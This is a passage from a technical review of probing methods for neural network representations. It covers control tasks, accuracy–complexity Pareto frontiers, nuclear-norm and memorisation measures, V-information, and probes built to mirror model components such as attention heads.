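Cross-entropy can be low because I(T; R) is high, meaning the representation contains a lot of information about T, or because D is low, meaning the probe has learned the task well. If H(T) is 1 bit, a cross-entropy of 0.4 bits could mean that the representation contains 0.6 bits of information about T and the probe is perfect, or that it contains the full bit and the probe fails to extract 0.4 bits of it.

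Each side is right about a different question. D is never negative, so in either case the representation holds at least 0.6 bits, and the probe could not have created them by learning. But if a second representation gives a cross-entropy of 0.9, the equation doesn't determine whether it holds less information or holds the same amount in a form that is harder to learn. Researchers who compare layers or models need to know which, and they can't find out from the cross-entropy alone.

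Zhu and Rudzicz go on to argue that selectivity and gain are nearly equivalent. If one measures selectivity by cross-entropy instead of accuracy, each criterion is a control cross-entropy minus the real one, and the two work out as

selectivity = I(T; R) + D(control) − D + constant

measured gain = true gain + D(control) − D

Both are accurate up to the constant when the probe fits the control about as well as it fits the real task. Nobody can check this, because computing either divergence requires the true probabilities.

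The derivation assumes that the control task's random labels are independent of the representation. They aren't if each word keeps its label and the representation identifies the word. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the same assumption in control tasks generally, after its prompt-based probe scored 74% on random word tags. The error matters little if the representation identifies every word, because it then changes only the constant. But if one layer no longer identifies some words that another does, that difference affects the comparison between the layers.

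To test the equivalence, Zhu and Rudzicz trained MLP probes for parts of speech in English, French and Spanish, with more than 10,000 settings of size, training time and regularisation. Both criteria tended to favour small probes, which seems to conflict with "Bigger Probes are Better". This may be because either score can rise when a probe does badly on the control. Pimentel and colleagues had avoided this by choosing the best probe separately for BERT and for the control.

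Zhu and Rudzicz report that selectivity and gain "highly agree", but the rank correlations between the two criteria were 0.16 in English, 0.09 in French and 0.14 in Spanish, where 1 would mean the same ranking and 0 no relation. They defend this by noting that switching between accuracy and cross-entropy within a single criterion gave correlations just as low, from 0.06 to 0.18. That is better evidence that all these rankings are unstable than that any two of them agree. A researcher who chose a probe by selectivity could easily have chosen a very different one by gain.

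## The case for reporting the whole curve of accuracy against complexity

Because criteria for choosing a single probe disagree so much, Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues (2020), in *Pareto Probing*, propose training many probes, from very simple to very expressive, and reporting the best accuracy at each level of complexity. Some of them had argued for powerful probes earlier the same year, and Saphra had criticised linear ones, but here they treat accuracy and simplicity as competing goals. Lee and colleagues explain that the same accuracy is different evidence depending on how complex a probe was needed to reach it.

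### Why accuracy and simplicity each fail alone

A researcher who cares only about accuracy will keep enlarging and tuning the probe, as an engineer would when building a part-of-speech tagger. The resulting accuracy reflects the task more than the representation, because a perfect probe would do equally well on any representation that keeps sentences distinct.

Considering only a probe's simplicity is misleading because, in many probing tasks, most of the answer can be predicted from the word alone. Pimentel and colleagues built a dictionary that gives each word its most common tag in the training data and gives unknown words the most common tag overall. It tagged 86% of English words correctly, and between 72% and 87% in four other languages. A very simple probe can hardly use more than a word's identity, so it does best on one-hot vectors, which contain only that. By that standard, a word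 list would represent grammar better than BERT does. In 2019, Hewitt and Manning limited the rank of their syntax probe and found that BERT did better than ELMo at every rank, but they did not include one-hot vectors in the comparison.

### The frontier and the area under it

A probe is Pareto optimal if no other probe is both simpler and more accurate. The Pareto optimal probes form the Pareto frontier, and a researcher can plot one frontier for each representation. If BERT's frontier lies above fastText's everywhere, BERT gives higher accuracy at whatever complexity a reader prefers. If the frontiers cross, the better representation depends on the complexity, and the plot shows where one overtakes the other.

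To summarise a frontier in one number, Pimentel and colleagues use its hypervolume, which with two goals is simply the area under the curve. Suppose complexity runs from 0 to 1, and the frontier has three probes: one with complexity 0.2 and accuracy 0.6, one at 0.5 with accuracy 0.8, and one at 0.9 with accuracy 0.85. Below 0.2 there is no probe, so the curve is at zero. From 0.2 to 0.5 the best accuracy available is 0.6, from 0.5 to 0.9 it is 0.8, and after that it is 0.85:

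0.3 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.85 = 0.585

A fourth probe with complexity 0.6 and accuracy 0.7 would add nothing, because the probe at 0.5 is both simpler and more accurate.

Curves with different shapes can have the same area. A second representation whose only frontier probe has complexity 0.1 and accuracy 0.65 would also score 0.9 × 0.65 = 0.585, although it is much better than the first for simple probes and much worse for expressive ones. Pimentel and colleagues therefore advise against reporting the hypervolume without the curve.

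The result also depends on where the complexity scale ends. Some measures have no upper limit, so the researcher must set one. In the example, doubling the maximum halves every probe's position on the scale, and the first representation then wins by 0.72 to 0.62 instead of tying. Halving the maximum makes the second one win by 0.52 to 0.36. Pimentel and colleagues set the maximum at 400 for one of their measures, the nuclear norm, in their labelling tasks.

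### Rank and nuclear norm

Complexity is harder to define than accuracy. For linear probes, one measure is the rank of the weight matrix W. To limit the rank to r, the researcher writes W as the product of two smaller matrices. The first condenses the representation into r weighted sums, and the second computes every label's score from those r numbers. With 17 part-of-speech tags, a rank-1 probe must place every word on a single line, while a rank-17 probe has no restriction.

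Rank is easy to interpret, but it cannot exceed the number of labels. For a yes-or-no property, only the difference between the two scores matters, so rank 1 is always enough. Rank therefore cannot distinguish simple probes from complex ones for such a property, even though a wide linear probe can memorise many arbitrary labels.

The nuclear norm gives a finer scale. A matrix stretches space by different amounts along different perpendicular directions, and these amounts are its singular values. The rank counts the singular values that are above zero, and the nuclear norm adds them up. If they are 3, 2 and 0, the rank is 2 and the nuclear norm is 5. The researcher adds the norm to the training loss as a penalty:

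loss = total cross-entropy + λ × nuclear norm of W

When λ is zero, the probe is trained as usual. A larger λ shrinks the singular values and pushes some of them to exactly zero, which lowers the rank. The loss is still convex, so training remains reliable. Training the probe with many values of λ gives the points of the curve.

The nuclear norm depends on the scale of the activations. Doubling every activation and halving every weight leaves Wh unchanged. The new probe makes the same predictions and has the same rank, but its nuclear norm is half as large, so a representation with larger activations appears to need simpler probes. Comparing BERT with fastText by nuclear norm makes sense only after bringing their activations to a common scale.

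One-hot vectors have a further advantage in *Pareto Probing*. Pimentel and colleagues trained a vector for each word along with the probe, but the penalty applied only to W. Training could therefore lengthen the word vectors and shrink W to match, which lowers the penalty without changing any prediction. This may partly explain why one-hot vectors did so well at low norms.

The nuclear norm of any linear probe can also be made as close to zero as one likes without losing accuracy. Halving both W and b halves the norm and every label's score, but the highest-scoring label stays the same, and this can be repeated indefinitely. A trade-off between norm and accuracy appears only because training minimises cross-entropy, which rewards confident predictions and therefore large weights.

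Pimentel and colleagues distinguish between the capacity of a probe family, which is a hard limit on the functions its weights can express, and the bias of its training, which is a softer influence on which of those functions the probe is likely to learn. Limiting the rank reduces capacity, whereas the nuclear-norm penalty changes only the bias. Capacity is therefore the relevant measure for judging whether the probe could have computed the property by itself, and a low nuclear norm does not rule that out.

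### Memorising random labels

An MLP has several weight matrices with nonlinear functions between them, so the rank of one matrix is a poor measure of its complexity. Pimentel and colleagues instead measure how well a probe design can memorise. They shuffle the labels among all the words in the training set, train a new probe on the shuffled data, and record its accuracy on the same data. The shuffled labels are unrelated to the words, so the probe has to memorise them to do better than always guessing the most common label.

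Fitting shuffled labels is harder than Hewitt and Liang's control task, which a probe could solve with a lookup table that gives each word a label. With shuffled labels, "run" may be labeled a noun in one sentence and a comma in the next, so the probe has to distinguish between occurrences of the same word.

Learning theory has similar measures. Rademacher complexity also measures how well a family of probes can fit random labels on real inputs. The Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension is the size of the largest set of points that the family can label in every possible way. For linear probes with 768 activations and a constant, it is 769.

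In a second version of the test, Pimentel and colleagues also shuffle the words before running the model. The input keeps its natural word frequencies but loses its syntax, so a probe can no longer use the structure of real sentences to help it memorise. For labelling tasks in English, shuffling the words changed the hypervolumes of BERT and its variants by 0.01 at most. In full dependency parsing, a harder task, probes memorised much less from shuffled words than from real sentences.

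These tests work for any probe design and need no change to the training procedure. But the complexity score depends on the representation as well as the probe. fastText gives "run" the same vector in every sentence, so no probe, however large, can memorise a different label for each occurrence. The same MLP therefore tends to count as simpler on fastText than on BERT, which moves fastText's curve to the left and enlarges the area under it.

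A probe's measured complexity also depends on the size of the dataset. Almost any probe can memorise ten examples, so the same design counts as more complex on a small corpus than on a large one. This makes hypervolumes hard to compare across languages. The test also uses a separate training run, so it measures how much a probe can memorise when there is nothing else to learn, which may be far more than it memorises on the real task.

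### Five languages and three tasks

Pimentel and colleagues probed multilingual BERT in Basque, English, Finnish, Marathi and Turkish, and two BERT variants, ALBERT and RoBERTa, in English. Their baselines were fastText, one-hot vectors and a fixed random vector for each word. For every combination of language, representation and labelling task, they trained 50 linear probes with a nuclear-norm penalty, 50 with a limit on rank, and 50 MLPs with zero to five layers and between 32 and 1,024 hidden units. (An MLP with zero layers is a linear probe.)

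The nuclear norm was used to measure probe complexity for part-of-speech labelling in Basque, Finnish and Turkish. At every level of complexity, one-hot vectors, fastText vectors or both beat BERT. One-hot vectors did best with the simplest probes, but the area under their whole curve (the hypervolume) was slightly smaller than BERT's, while fastText's was larger. In Finnish, for example, the hypervolume was 0.90 for fastText, 0.86 for BERT and 0.84 for one-hot vectors.

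When complexity was measured by rank, BERT outperformed fastText in every language except Turkish. Rank does not depend on the scale of the activations, so differences in scale may explain some of BERT's poor results when complexity was measured by the nuclear norm.

The MLP curves showed hardly any trade-off, because probes that could memorise little were about as accurate as those that could memorise a lot. Pimentel and colleagues concluded that part-of-speech labelling was too easy to reveal what BERT had learned. They thought the same of labelling dependency arcs, where the probe receives two connected words and names the relation between them.

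They therefore turned to full dependency parsing, in which the probe must find the word that each word depends on. Their probe passes every word's representation through two MLPs, one for its role as a head and one for its role as a dependent. It scores each possible pair by multiplying together the head's output, a matrix and the dependent's output, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities over the candidate heads. They based the probe on an existing parser but removed the component that reads the sentence in order, so most of the information about context has to come from the representations.

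The gap between BERT and the baselines grew. These are the English hypervolumes with shuffled-label accuracy as the measure of complexity:

| Task | BERT | fastText | Random vectors | One-hot vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part-of-speech labelling | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Dependency arc labelling | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.61 | 0.64 |
| Dependency parsing | 0.57 | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.32 |

BERT also scored higher than fastText on parsing in Basque, Finnish and Turkish, by 0.04 to 0.13, but fastText scored slightly higher in Marathi, with 0.27 against BERT's 0.25.

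Pimentel and colleagues take this as evidence that probing needs harder tasks. A task that depends on the whole sentence would plausibly show more of what a contextual model adds. However, they partly judge a task by whether BERT wins, and BERT may in fact add little to part-of-speech labelling. Harder tasks also need more elaborate probes, since linear probes did worse than MLPs on parsing. This makes the old question of how much of the accuracy comes from the probe itself more important.

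### Letting the data choose the complexity

*Probing as Quantifying Inductive Bias* (Immer, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues, 2021) returns to a single number but allows each representation its own probe. It scores each pair of representation and probe design by its Bayesian evidence, which is the probability that the design gives to the correct training labels, averaged over all the weights the probe could have before training. Weights that are more likely under a prior distribution count for more in the average.

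Ten examples with yes-or-no labels allow 1,024 possible labellings. A design flexible enough to spread its probability evenly over all of them gives the correct one a probability of 1/1,024. A design that spreads it evenly over only 16, including the correct one, gives it 1/16, and a design that cannot produce the correct labelling gives it zero. The evidence is therefore highest for the simplest design that can explain the labels. A representation's score is the evidence of its best probe.

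Random vectors did not beat pretrained representations on this measure in any of 28 tasks. A linear probe was enough for the random vectors, while BERT sometimes did better with a nonlinear one. fastText still beat BERT on some tasks about word forms and syntax. Immer and colleagues also found that some linear probes were too complex for their task and overfitted. Pimentel and colleagues had assumed that their linear probes were too simple to overfit.

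Random vectors have sometimes beaten trained ones. In *Pareto Probing*, for example, random vectors had a hypervolume of 0.52 on Marathi part-of-speech labelling and BERT had 0.50, with shuffled-label accuracy as the measure of complexity. Immer and colleagues call such results nonsensical, which is too strong, because a fixed random vector still identifies its word, and that helps to predict the part of speech. But the random vectors' lead may come from the complexity measure, since they don't vary with context and probes on them can memorise fewer shuffled labels.

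The drawback of evidence is that it depends on the prior. Pimentel and colleagues had already objected that description-length measures let a researcher pick a prior that could favour certain probes. Drawing a frontier has a similar problem, because the researcher still has to pick a complexity measure, and BERT's rank against fastText changed with that choice.

### Plotting error against the amount of training data

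Complexity can also mean the number of examples a probe needs. *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors* (Whitney, Song and colleagues, 2020) plots a probe's cross-entropy on new data against the number of training examples. Several existing measures correspond to parts of this curve. An ordinary held-out score is the curve's height at one dataset size, and minimum description length is the area under the curve up to that size. Mutual information depends on the curve's height with unlimited data and a sufficiently expressive probe.

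The curves of two representations can cross, as an example in the paper shows. Suppose each input is a string of 100 bits, and the label is 1 if an odd number of bits in certain fixed positions are 1. One representation is the raw string, and the other is a copy of the label that is wrong 10% of the time. The noisy copy gives 90% accuracy almost immediately but can never do better. With the raw string, a learner that solves the right system of equations is close to chance with 50 examples and almost always perfect with 200. A researcher would therefore choose the noisy copy with 50 examples but the raw string with 200.

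Whitney and colleagues observed the same reversal with real data. They compared three representations of handwritten digits: the raw pixels, the last hidden layer of a network trained on photographs, and the compressed code of a network trained to reconstruct the digits. With 60 examples, the compressed code had the lowest loss, at 0.70. With about 32,000 examples, it had the highest, at 0.13, compared with 0.05 for the network trained on photographs.

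They therefore fix a target loss in advance and count the examples that a probe needs to reach it. For part-of-speech labelling with ELMo and a target loss of 0.1, the middle of three layers needed about 238,000 examples. The top layer needed the full dataset of about 475,000, and the bottom layer did not reach the target even with all of it. If the dataset is too small, they report a lower bound on the number of examples needed instead of ranking the layers prematurely.

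The number still depends on the probe and on how it learns, as Whitney and colleagues acknowledge. In the example with 100 bits, the raw string rates better only because the learner is designed to solve the right kind of equations. If the label depends on two or more positions, a linear probe cannot compute it from the raw string, for the same reason it fails on exclusive-or.

Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, drew such curves for 20 language models, with between 32 and a million labels. Their probes detect false statements, harmful requests, jailbreaks and similar things. They measure error as 1 − AUROC, so chance is 0.5. For the larger of their two probe designs, the error roughly follows

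error = E + (0.5 − E) × B / (B + D√N)

With B/√N labels, a probe's error is halfway between chance and the lowest error that probes on that model can reach. Here N is the model's size in billions of parameters, and B is a constant fitted to the data. For true and false statements and the Qwen2.5 models, B was 3,400, so the formula gives about 1,300 labels for the model with 7 billion parameters. Bigger models need fewer labels to reach the halfway point, and their lowest reachable error also falls by about 14% each time the model doubles in size.

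The best probe again depended on the amount of data. The smaller design is a linear probe on the last token at one layer. The larger one reads every layer, scores every token and takes the highest smoothed score. On the 7-billion-parameter model it has 100,352 weights, 28 times as many. For the 32-billion-parameter model, the smaller design did better with fewer than about 9,100 labels and the larger one did better with more. (Some of that advantage may come from reading more of the model, rather than from greater expressiveness.)

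### Curves on large language models

Drawing these curves takes many training runs. For example, testing 50 complexity settings for each of two kinds of probe, on two tasks and twelve layers, means training 2,400 probes. *Does My Representation Capture X?* (Ferreira, Rozanova and colleagues, 2021) introduced Probe-Ably, a tool that automates the work. It measures the complexity of linear probes by nuclear norm and that of MLPs by number of parameters, so the two kinds of curve do not share an axis. It also plots selectivity, because a fall in selectivity is a sign that the probe has become expressive enough to memorise. *Do Transformers Encode a Foundational Ontology?* (2022) used the tool to train 50 probes of varying complexity.

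Ferreira and colleagues advise researchers to compare trends rather than single points, and to trust a difference between representations more if it holds over a wide range of complexities. They also recommend comparing representations of the same width, because narrower ones may reach their best accuracy at lower complexity and look better than they are.

Sometimes the curve is flat from the start. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) tested whether probes could tell singular from plural words in Pythia, a family of open language models. On the smallest model, a linear probe with 513 parameters had a balanced accuracy of 0.919. A quadratic probe, which also uses the product of every pair of activations, had 131,841 parameters and scored 0.917. It took 44 minutes to train, while the linear probe took 38 seconds. For this property, the curve gives no reason to use a more expressive probe.

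Abdelwahab, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *What are They Thinking?*, found a clearer trade-off. They trained linear probes to detect whether a text was about ambition, using either all of a layer's activations or a small number of principal components, the directions in which the activations vary most across a set of texts. In layer 15 of Llama-3-8B, accuracy was 74% with 20 components, 80% with 80 and 91% with all 4,096 activations. But in the first layer of a small Qwen2.5 model, accuracy was 74% with 80 components and only 69% with all 896 activations, probably because the larger probe overfitted, so the full probe was not on the frontier.

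Reducing the representation simplifies the probe but also discards information. A concept may lie along a direction in which texts vary little, and a probe on 20 components would then miss it, even if one weighted sum of the original activations could detect it. Low accuracy with few components therefore does not prove that a property needs a complex probe.

Abdelwahab and colleagues also trained probes on random labels and found that accuracy fell to about 50%, which they take as evidence that the probes do not learn the concepts themselves. However, they measured accuracy on a test set with the original labels, where a probe trained on random labels should score about 50% however much it has memorised. Training accuracy, as in *Pareto Probing*, would have shown how much the probes could memorise.

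Probe families are easier to compare when each contains the one before, because it is then clear which has more capacity. *Beyond Linear Probes* (2025) trains a single polynomial in the activations and then cuts it off at any chosen degree. The first-degree part is a linear probe, the second degree adds products of pairs of activations, and so on.

*GateWatch* (Spanioli and David, 2026) measures a probe's complexity in logic gates. Its probes use features from sparse autoencoders, networks that re-express a representation as thousands of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Each probe treats features as on or off and combines a handful of them with operations such as AND and exclusive-or. Across 24 tasks on the language model Gemma-2-9B, probes with at most five gates averaged 80.5%, compared with 81.7% for a probe on all 16,384 features of one layer.

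This comparison understates how much accuracy the small probes lose, because they could draw on every token and all 42 layers, while the larger probe read only the last token at one layer. When Spanioli and David gave both the same access, the five-gate probes fell to 74.0%, while circuits with about 6,200 gates reached 79.2%. Accuracy therefore did depend on complexity.

A curve of accuracy against gate count also leaves out the search for good features among millions of candidates. Logistic regression, a decision tree and an MLP all scored within 0.2 points of the five-gate circuits when they used the same features, so the choice of features seems to have mattered much more than how the probe combined them.

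In *The Architectural Bottleneck Principle*, Pimentel and colleagues object that work on probe complexity does not consider how the model itself uses the information. Rank, memorisation and the number of training examples all describe the probe or its training. A frontier can show that recovering a property takes a rank-10 probe or a two-layer MLP, but not whether any component of the model could recover it.

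## The case for building the probe like the part of the model that reads the representation

Whether a component could recover a property depends on what it can compute. In *The Architectural Bottleneck Principle*, Pimentel and colleagues therefore give the probe the component's own architecture. To find out how much an attention head or a feed-forward layer could extract from a given layer's representations, the researcher trains a new component of the same kind on them. The new component starts with random weights and is trained on labelled examples to predict the property.

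### Information for a particular reader

Mutual information can't express this idea, because it assumes a reader that can compute anything. V-information, which Xu and colleagues introduced, depends on the reader. Let V be a family of functions that each turn a representation into a probability for every label. The V-entropy of a property T given the representation R is the lowest average cross-entropy that the family allows:

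H_V(T | R) = lowest average of log₂(1/q(t | r)) for any q in V

H_V(T) is the same quantity for functions in V that ignore the representation. The V-information is the difference:

I_V(R → T) = H_V(T) − H_V(T | R)

In the exclusive-or example, the two activations x and y have 1 bit of mutual information with the label. Their V-information is zero if V contains only linear probes, and 1 bit if V contains small MLPs. If a later layer adds the product xy along a separate direction, the linear V-information rises from zero to 1 bit. Computation can therefore increase V-information, although by the data processing inequality it cannot increase mutual information.

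Hewitt and colleagues showed that training a probe to minimise cross-entropy amounts to estimating V-information. The estimate also splits the divergence D, by which a probe's cross-entropy exceeds H(T | R), into two parts:

D = [H_V(T | R) − H(T | R)] + [cross-entropy − H_V(T | R)]

The first bracket is the shortfall from restricting the probe to V, and the second is the shortfall from imperfect training. Both count as error in the argument for powerful probes, but under the architectural bottleneck principle only the second does, because the first is part of what the researcher wants to measure.

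The second part can be large, because V-information depends on the best function in V, whether or not a probe could learn that function. For the encrypted label, the V-information is the full bit if V is a family of sufficiently large MLPs, though a trained probe would recover none of it.

Hewitt and colleagues also say that the reason for choosing a particular V must come from outside the theory. The architectural bottleneck principle provides one by requiring V to contain exactly the functions that the component could compute with some setting of its weights.

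Two earlier positions then become special cases. The last layer of a language model is a linear map followed by softmax, so a probe that copies it is a linear probe. If the reader can compute anything, V-information equals mutual information, and the researcher should train the most powerful probe available. (*Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* also starts from the last layer, but derives a family of polynomial probes from its symmetries instead of copying its form.)

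### The attentional probe

Pimentel and colleagues applied the principle to attention heads, the only components of a transformer that combine information from several words, and asked how much a head could extract about syntax. A head multiplies each word's representation by two matrices, the key matrix K and the query matrix Q. It then scores every pair of words i and j:

score(i, j) = (K rᵢ) · (Q rⱼ)

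For each i, a softmax over all j turns the scores into attention weights wᵢⱼ. In the models that Pimentel and colleagues studied, K and Q each reduce a word's 768 activations to 64 numbers, so the two matrices have 98,304 weights in total.

The property is the sentence's dependency tree, in which one word attaches to an artificial root and every other word attaches to the word it depends on. The probe treats each attention weight as the score of one possible edge, and a tree's probability is

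product of the tree's edge weights / sum of such products over all possible trees

Take "Dogs bark". Suppose the weight for attaching "bark" to the root is 0.7 and the weight for attaching "dogs" to "bark" is 0.6. The correct tree has a product of 0.42. If the weights for the reverse tree are 0.3 and 0.2, its product is 0.06, and the correct tree has a probability of 0.42/0.48, or 87.5%. A sentence of 15 words, the average in the English data, has about 29 quadrillion possible trees, but a result called the matrix–tree theorem gives their sum from a determinant. Training adjusts K and Q to make the annotated trees more probable. (Attention probes used as monitors, such as those in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, instead use attention to pool all the tokens into one score.)

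The probe copies only the part of the head that computes attention weights. A real head then uses those weights to mix information from different words. The probe also compares whole trees, which a real head does not do. This helps the probe by ruling out inconsistent sets of edges, such as two words that each depend on the other.

Pimentel and colleagues estimated that an English sentence holds 31.2 bits of information about its tree. The attentional probe extracted up to 28.0 bits from BERT, 27.7 from ALBERT and 25.5 from RoBERTa, or 90%, 89% and 82% of the total. They call this share the V-coefficient:

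V-coefficient = I_V(R → T) / I(R; T)

The best layer was the seventh in BERT and ALBERT and the ninth in RoBERTa. The probe extracted much less from an untrained transformer with BERT's architecture than from BERT. Mutual information would not show this difference if both networks give different sentences different representations.

The probe's form also affected the result. Hewitt and Manning's syntax probe used one matrix where an attention head has two, K and Q. When Pimentel and colleagues forced K and Q to be equal, which gives the pair (i, j) the same score as (j, i), the best English result was about 23 bits. The symmetric probe therefore missed about 5 bits that an attention head could extract.

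The percentages are less certain than the comparisons. The 31.2 bits came from the best deep probe that Pimentel and colleagues could train, so the true total may be higher. If it were 40 bits, BERT's share would be 70%. V-information can also exceed mutual information if the functions in V can't reproduce the frequencies of the labels. Suppose the representation reveals a balanced yes-or-no label, but every function in V must give one answer a probability of 0.9 and the other 0.1. The V-information is then about 1.6 bits, though the label has only 1 bit of entropy. A linear probe avoids this because its constants can match the label frequencies. For trees, Pimentel and colleagues estimated H_V(T) by replacing the representations with learned vectors for word positions. If that baseline predicted trees less well than it could have, the probe's score would be too high.

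### What a component could use and what it does use

Pimentel and colleagues also applied the tree formula to the attention weights of BERT's own heads. No head produced trees that closely resembled the annotated ones. Syntax may be divided among the heads, with each tracking a few kinds of dependency, or the heads may use the representations for something else. Either way, a new head trained on labelled trees could extract far more syntax than any existing head expressed in its attention weights.

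In theory, the V-information is an upper limit on what a real head uses, and Pimentel and colleagues treat the probe's score as that limit. But the measured score may fall below the V-information when training is imperfect, so a low score is some evidence but not proof that a component could not use a property.

The model's last layer allows a cleaner comparison, because there the probe and the component can have the same form. He, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Read Out*, studied how language models learn to choose between "is" and "are" after phrases such as "The keys to the cabinet". The last layer has a vector of weights for each word, and it prefers "are" when

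h · (w_are − w_is) > 0

A linear probe for whether the subject is plural computes the same kind of sum, with weights learned from labels. In Pythia-6.9B after 512 training steps, about 0.4% of the way through training, the probe was nearly perfect while the model's own choice was at chance. Probes on the prompt's tokens alone were also near chance, so the words alone did not reveal the answer.

The last layer was capable of the computation, so the whole gap came from its weights. He and colleagues then trained four small models from the same starting point and varied how fast the last layer learned. A similar gap between probe and output closed sooner when the last layer learned faster. It closed by step 2,048 in the slowest run and by step 1,024 in the others. They trained only one model per setting, each with 31 million parameters, so the effect may differ in larger models.

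*From Representation to Readout* (2026) makes the same separation for text that a model may have seen in training. It measures what a linear probe can recover from a layer, then applies the model's frozen last layer to the same representations. It avoids the tuned lens, a method that trains a translator for each layer to match the model's final output, because the translators learn to do some of the computation of later layers. The output of such a trained reader may therefore reflect computation that the model has not yet done at the layer being studied.

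### Which reader should set the limit?

A researcher can use the principle to decide how to build a probe for a given component, but not which component to choose. The model may be able to extract a property that one of its components cannot. For example, a head in layer 8 may be unable to extract a property from layer 7, but layers 8 and 9 may transform the representation so that a head in layer 10 can extract it.

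Choosing all the remaining layers as the reader would solve this problem, but their combined family V is so large that V-information comes close to mutual information, which hardly distinguishes one layer from another. The probe would also be very hard to train. Pimentel and colleagues concede that a family resembling all of BERT would probably give a vacuous measure, because the error from training would outweigh the effect of the architecture. They expect training to work well enough for smaller families, such as a single head.

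Even one component can be large. A feed-forward layer in the smaller version of BERT has 3,072 hidden units, so a part-of-speech probe of that size would have about three times as many as the MLP that learned random word tags with 92.8% accuracy. The principle would permit this probe, which is appropriate for studying what a feed-forward layer could compute after training on part-of-speech tags. But the probe's success would be weak evidence of what the model had learned, so a researcher would still need control tasks or an untrained network for comparison.

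Another option is to use the actual weights of the part of the model that reads the representation. Prompting does this with all the remaining layers. In *Language models represent more about emphasis than they can tell you* (2026), a linear probe recovered information about spoken emphasis that the same model did not report when prompted, even though the model had many nonlinear layers. Its weights may not have been set up for that task, but it may also have misunderstood the instructions, so prompting doesn't isolate what later layers can extract.

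Model stitching connects the early layers of one network to the later layers of another through a small trained map, and tests whether the combination still performs its task. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) restricts that map to a set of allowed functions, V. The later layers do only what they learned in their original network, and a simple map can add little computation of its own. The researcher still has to choose how simple the map should be, and the method tests whether a representation supports the second network's task, not whether it contains an arbitrary property.

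### Letting the research goal choose the probe

Ivanova and colleagues argue in *Probing Artificial Neural Networks* that no single principle should settle the matter, because researchers use probes for different purposes. They distinguish decoders, which predict a property from activations as the probes above do, from encoders, which predict activations from properties. Their advice for five goals is as follows:

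| Goal | Suitable probe |
|---|---|
| Find out whether a property is predictable at all | A decoder of any expressiveness |
| Compare sets of properties as descriptions of a system | Usually an encoder, with care if one set is much richer |
| Find activations to change in an intervention | A decoder or an encoder, with no fixed limit on expressiveness |
| Find out whether later parts of the system could use a property | A decoder that imitates those parts |
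| Discover how the system organises a property | A probe whose form is the hypothesis, preferably a simple one |

Neuroscience has examples of several of these goals. A researcher who wants to predict a clinical disorder from brain data needs accuracy and doesn't need the decoder to be linear. A researcher who wants to know whether syntax or meaning better explains brain activity during reading can train an encoder on each and compare how much of the activity each encoder predicts. The architectural bottleneck principle serves the fourth goal, and it specifies what it means for a probe to imitate the parts of the model that read the representation.

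A researcher's goal can require a limit on the probe's expressiveness without determining where to set it. *Beyond linear regression* (Ivanova, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2022) considers whether an early or a late layer of an image network better predicts activity in the inferotemporal cortex. A powerful encoder could transform the early layer's features into the late layer's and erase the difference.

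A probe with a plausible form can still use different information from the system. *Beyond linear regression* argues that the linear decoders common in neuroscience can be too greedy as well as too limited, because they can combine signals from all over the brain that no single region receives. Ritchie and colleagues cite an experiment in which a linear decoder identified the direction of visual motion with 86% accuracy from the primary visual cortex but only 65% from area V5/MT, which specialises in motion. The decoder may have relied on a large-scale bias in the brain scans that neurons do not use.

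Researchers who probe artificial networks can record exactly the activations that the next component receives. This removes errors from blurred measurements, but training can still give the probe weights that no component has.

The goal can also determine what other inputs the probe should receive. Hewitt and colleagues wanted to know what each layer of ELMo adds to the word embeddings, so they trained one probe on the embedding alone and another on the embedding and the layer together. They call this conditional probing. When they probed each layer without the embedding, the first contextual layer had 0.04 bits more V-information about parts of speech than the second. When the probe also had the embedding, the gap was only 0.02 bits, so about half of the original gap came from information that the embedding already supplied. The smaller gap is relevant to what the layers have computed, but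 the larger one matters for a component that receives only the second layer, because that component can't use the embedding to recover what the layer has lost. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) adds an upper limit to this kind of comparison, which is how well the full input could predict the property.

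## The case for probes between linear maps and deep networks

Some researchers restrict the form of a probe as well as its size. If they suspect that a property depends on two features jointly, they can use a probe that does little more than multiply two weighted sums of the activations. Such a probe can solve exclusive-or, which a linear probe cannot, and its success suggests how the property relates to the activations. An MLP that solves the same task is less informative, because its hidden units could have combined the activations in many ways. Restricting the form in this way follows the advice of Ivanova and colleagues to treat the probe's form as the hypothesis when the goal is to discover how a system organises a property.

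### What each family can read

In this table, d is the number of activations in a representation h. The last two probes reduce the representations of two tokens, h₁ and h₂, to r numbers each and then score the pair. Their totals assume r is 64.

| Probe | Score | Weights | With d = 4,096 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | w·h + b | d + 1 | 4,097 |
| MLP with two hidden units | v₁ReLU(w₁·h + b₁) + v₂ReLU(w₂·h + b₂) + b | 2d + 5 | 8,197 |
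| Rank-one product | α(u·h + a)(v·h + c) + w·h + b | 3d + 4 | 12,292 |
| Full quadratic | all products of two activations, plus a linear part | (d + 1)(d + 2)/2 | 8,394,753 |
| Full cubic | the same, plus all products of three | (d + 1)(d + 2)(d + 3)/6 | about 11.5 billion |
| Distance | ‖Bh₁ − Bh₂‖² | rd | 262,144 |
| Bilinear | (Kh₁)·(Qh₂) | 2rd | 524,288 |

Low-rank linear probes are less expressive than all of these. With 17 labels, a rank-5 probe has 20,582 weights, compared with 69,649 for an unrestricted linear probe, which can read everything the rank-5 probe can.

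When u picks out the feature x and v picks out y, a rank-one product equals xy, which is their exclusive-or. A rank-one product can also detect a middle range, because c − (w·h)² is positive only when w·h is close to zero. A linear score can't do this because it can only rise or fall along a direction. The full quadratic adds sums of several products, such as x₁x₂ + x₃x₄. The exclusive-or of three features, xyz, needs degree three.

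An MLP with two hidden units solves exclusive-or too. It can also stay constant over a range of inputs and change only beyond a threshold, which no polynomial can do.

A linear probe on a pair of tokens computes w₁·h₁ + w₂·h₂ + b, so the contribution of one token never depends on the other. It therefore cannot compute an exclusive-or, such as whether two tokens differ in number. Suppose each token has an activation that is +1 for singular and −1 for plural, x in one token and y in the other. The squared distance (x − y)² is 0 if the tokens agree and 4 if they differ, so a distance probe can tell these cases apart. But the distance is the same when the tokens are swapped, so the probe cannot tell which of two words depends on the other. A bilinear probe can, because it treats the two tokens differently, as an attention head does.

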